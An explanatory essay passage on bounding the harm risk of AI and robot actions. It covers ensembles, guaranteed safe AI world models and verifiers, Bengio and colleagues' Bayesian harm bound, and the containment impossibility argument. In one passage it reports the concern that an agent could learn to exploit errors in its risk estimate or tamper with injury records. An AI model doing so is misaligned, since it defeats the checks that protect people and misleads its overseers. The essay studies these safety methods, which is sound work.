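Engineers can also train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. If five models have independent errors, averaging their predictions for each action raises the lowest of the 20 predicted risks from 1.3 to about 3.3 per cent. A more pessimistic rule uses the highest of the five predictions for each action. The lowest of those 20 figures is then about 5 per cent on average, which happens to match the true risk.

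These gains disappear if the models make the same mistakes, which can happen when they are all trained on the same recordings. Wang and colleagues warn of this common-mode failure in systems whose prediction and evaluation share data or internal representations.

Another remedy is for the system to refuse any action outside the validated range, or to lower an action's score when the model's prediction is uncertain. MOPO, one of the defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, lowers the score. Both methods counter a planner that favours unfamiliar actions because the model has no data on their outcomes.

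None of these remedies would help the mopping robot whose simulator treats every floor as dry. Five simulators with this flaw would agree with one another, and even their most pessimistic prediction would leave out slips. Mopping a corridor is also the robot's most familiar task, so a check for unfamiliar situations would not flag it.

### The part of the risk that simulation can't estimate

If a harm occurs in the world, then either the model predicted it or the model was wrong in a way that matters. The probability of harm therefore can't exceed the sum of the two:

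P(harm) ≤ P(harm under the model) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

Here "wrong in a way that matters" means that someone gets hurt when the model shows nobody getting hurt.

Simulation estimates only the first term. If that term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 101 in 100,000. If engineers then improve the robot until the simulated risk is 1 in 10 million, the bound falls only to about 100 in 100,000.

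Evidence about the second term has to come from outside the simulator, through matched tests, incident reports and searches for omissions. By the rule for clean runs, 3,000 matched tests without an error that matters would put the second term below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Putting it below the delivery robot's threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such tests, and the result would hold only for the conditions tested.

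The second term also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that someone has proved safe within a model, where the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and ten steps per second, this guarantees a 94 per cent chance of staying safe for one minute, but less than 3 per cent for an hour. These are lower limits, so the real chances may be much higher. But the fall over time shows why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass again or switch to a safe mode.

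### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to prove a limit on the risk instead of relying on tests. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. Here is how each might look for a robot that carries boxes along a corridor:

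| Part | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| World model | The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and people move at up to 3 metres per second |
| Safety specification | The robot must never be moving when it touches someone |
| Verifier | A program that proves the robot's rule meets the specification for every movement the model allows |

At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres to stop. In that time a person can cover 2.1 metres. If the robot starts braking whenever someone comes within 2.55 metres, it will stop before any contact, whatever that person does. At 0.3 metres per second, the required distance falls to about 1.1 metres.

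This model allows people to make any movement up to a top speed, rather than predicting where they will go, and the proof has to cover every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. As a result, the robot can hardly ever reach full speed in a busy corridor.

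The guarantee holds only for situations that the model represents correctly. It doesn't cover someone on an electric scooter at 6 metres per second, a wet floor that lengthens the braking distance, or a box that falls off the robot if the model doesn't account for them. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. A proof can't show that engineers have met this requirement, so the problem of omitted harms remains.

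"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1 of 5 for the world model. Safety rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by another opaque AI system are at level 2 of 7 for the specification. Standardised tests are at level 2 of 10 for the verifier, while strong guarantees need level 8 or above. SafePred, the language-model guard for software agents, is near the bottom of all three scales.

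One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but a guarantee that includes a large uncertainty may be too weak to be useful. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing for ordinary injuries, because a robot can hurt someone without having an accurate model. Even if an AI system does have one, people may not be able to check it.

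### Bengio's harm bound

An engineer who isn't sure which model is right can keep several and weigh them by the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to bound the probability of harm. The paper assumes that one of the models is right, though no one knows which. Averaging the models' predictions could understate the danger if the others outweigh the right one. Using the highest probability of harm from any model would be safe, but some of the models may be absurd. The paper therefore uses the highest probability among the models that are still plausible given the data.

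Suppose a robot is about to carry a pan of hot soup across a kitchen, and it has four theories about the floor. It ranks them from most to least probable, then divides each theory's probability by the sum of that probability and those of all the theories ranked above it.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Predicted risk of a scald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
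| Damp | 25% | 29% | 0.5% |
| Wet | 10% | 10.5% | 4% |
| Oily | 5% | 5% | 30% |

The robot keeps every theory whose share is at least α, a number the engineer chooses, and uses the highest risk among them. With α at 8 per cent, it drops the oily-floor theory and gets a risk of 4 per cent. With α at 4 per cent, it keeps all four theories and gets 30 per cent. If the blocking threshold is 5 per cent, the robot carries the soup in the first case but not in the second. The ordinary weighted average of the risks is 2.1 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

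The guarantee says that if

α < δ × (the starting probability of the true theory)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the robot's figure is never below the true risk. Misleading data can make the true theory look unlikely for a while. But the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, so it probably stays on the list. If the four theories start out equally likely and the engineer wants 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 per cent. The robot then keeps the oily floor and doesn't carry the soup. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 5 in 100 million, which lets in some very strange theories.

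Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from one unchanging source. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk gives an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, and a robot that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce data of this kind.

Both results assume that the original list includes the true theory and gives it a probability above zero. If the floor is icy and no theory includes ice, the guarantee doesn't apply. More data would favour whichever listed theory fits the observations best, but that theory could still be badly wrong about the risk of a fall.

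### What happened in the test

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game. A program chooses one of 10 actions up to 25 times, and the rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten digits, each zero or one. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends. They ran 10,000 games for each version of the guard.

With a very small α, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the ordinary weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

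The true pattern was always on the list, so the main assumption held. But with 1,024 equally likely patterns, 95 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and in that range the guard blocks nearly everything. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the guarantee severely restricts the system than that it is practical.

Another version of the guard used the true risk of every action, and it still allowed frequent explosions when the threshold was 10 per cent. Taking 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. The threshold for a single action has to depend on how many actions the system will take.

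Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including excessive caution and the difficulty of calculating probabilities for realistic theories. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate, which would be a deliberate form of the optimizer's curse. An agent might also tamper with the records. The theories "this action hurts people" and "this action leads to a recorded injury" make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't show which is right.

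### Objections and proposals since 2024

In 2025, Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world without acting in it. According to Worden, it could answer questions about the effects of another system's proposed actions, giving several possible answers with their probabilities. Worden supports using probabilities but notes that Bengio doesn't say explicitly whether the AI would model people's minds and social lives, which Worden thinks it must.

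They also differ on how to build the model. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the probabilities with neural networks because exact calculation is too slow. Worden argues that the guard should consist of conventional software or explicit rules, because engineers can't prove anything useful about a large neural network. He has a point, since a guard built from neural networks adds its own errors to the second term of the bound. But nobody has written explicit rules that cover human social life, and Worden's paper only describes what such a model would need.

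Better theorem-proving programs would help the verifier, but someone would still have to validate the world model. In the corridor example, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, but finding out whether anyone will come through on a scooter is difficult.

### Can a program decide whether any program is harmful?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that a perfect check is impossible even in principle. Suppose a program called Harm could always correctly determine whether running any given program on a given input would hurt people. For any other program, T, someone could write a new program that runs T and, once T has finished, injures someone. The new program is harmful only if T eventually finishes. Running Harm on the new program would therefore show whether T ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine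 this for every T, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers need to check particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about containing AI, also notes that the result covers only the general case of arbitrary programs.

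Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, so limiting the check to simpler programs wouldn't help. CSER answers that engineers could keep even a very capable system from running arbitrary programs. This seems true of the robots and cars in use today, and it could also be true of more capable systems.

The proof also depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' requirement that a check block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A check that may refuse any program it can't clear doesn't have to allow every harmless one. It can always give an answer by running a program in isolation for, say, 10 million steps, allowing it if it finishes without harming anyone, and refusing it otherwise.

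The check can raise false alarms. An earlier version of the paper, from 2016, mentions a tiny program that makes marks on a tape and stops after 47,176,870 steps. The check would refuse this program, although it is harmless. The step limit matters less for a robot's next action, because ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second is only 100 steps.

A check with a step limit still needs an accurate description of the world. The input in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof includes the state of everything around the machine, but a real check has only what its sensors or engineers supply. Suppose a robot's program will injure someone only if a particular door is open. If the door is open but the check's description has it closed, the simulated program finishes after 100 steps without hurting anyone, and the check passes it.
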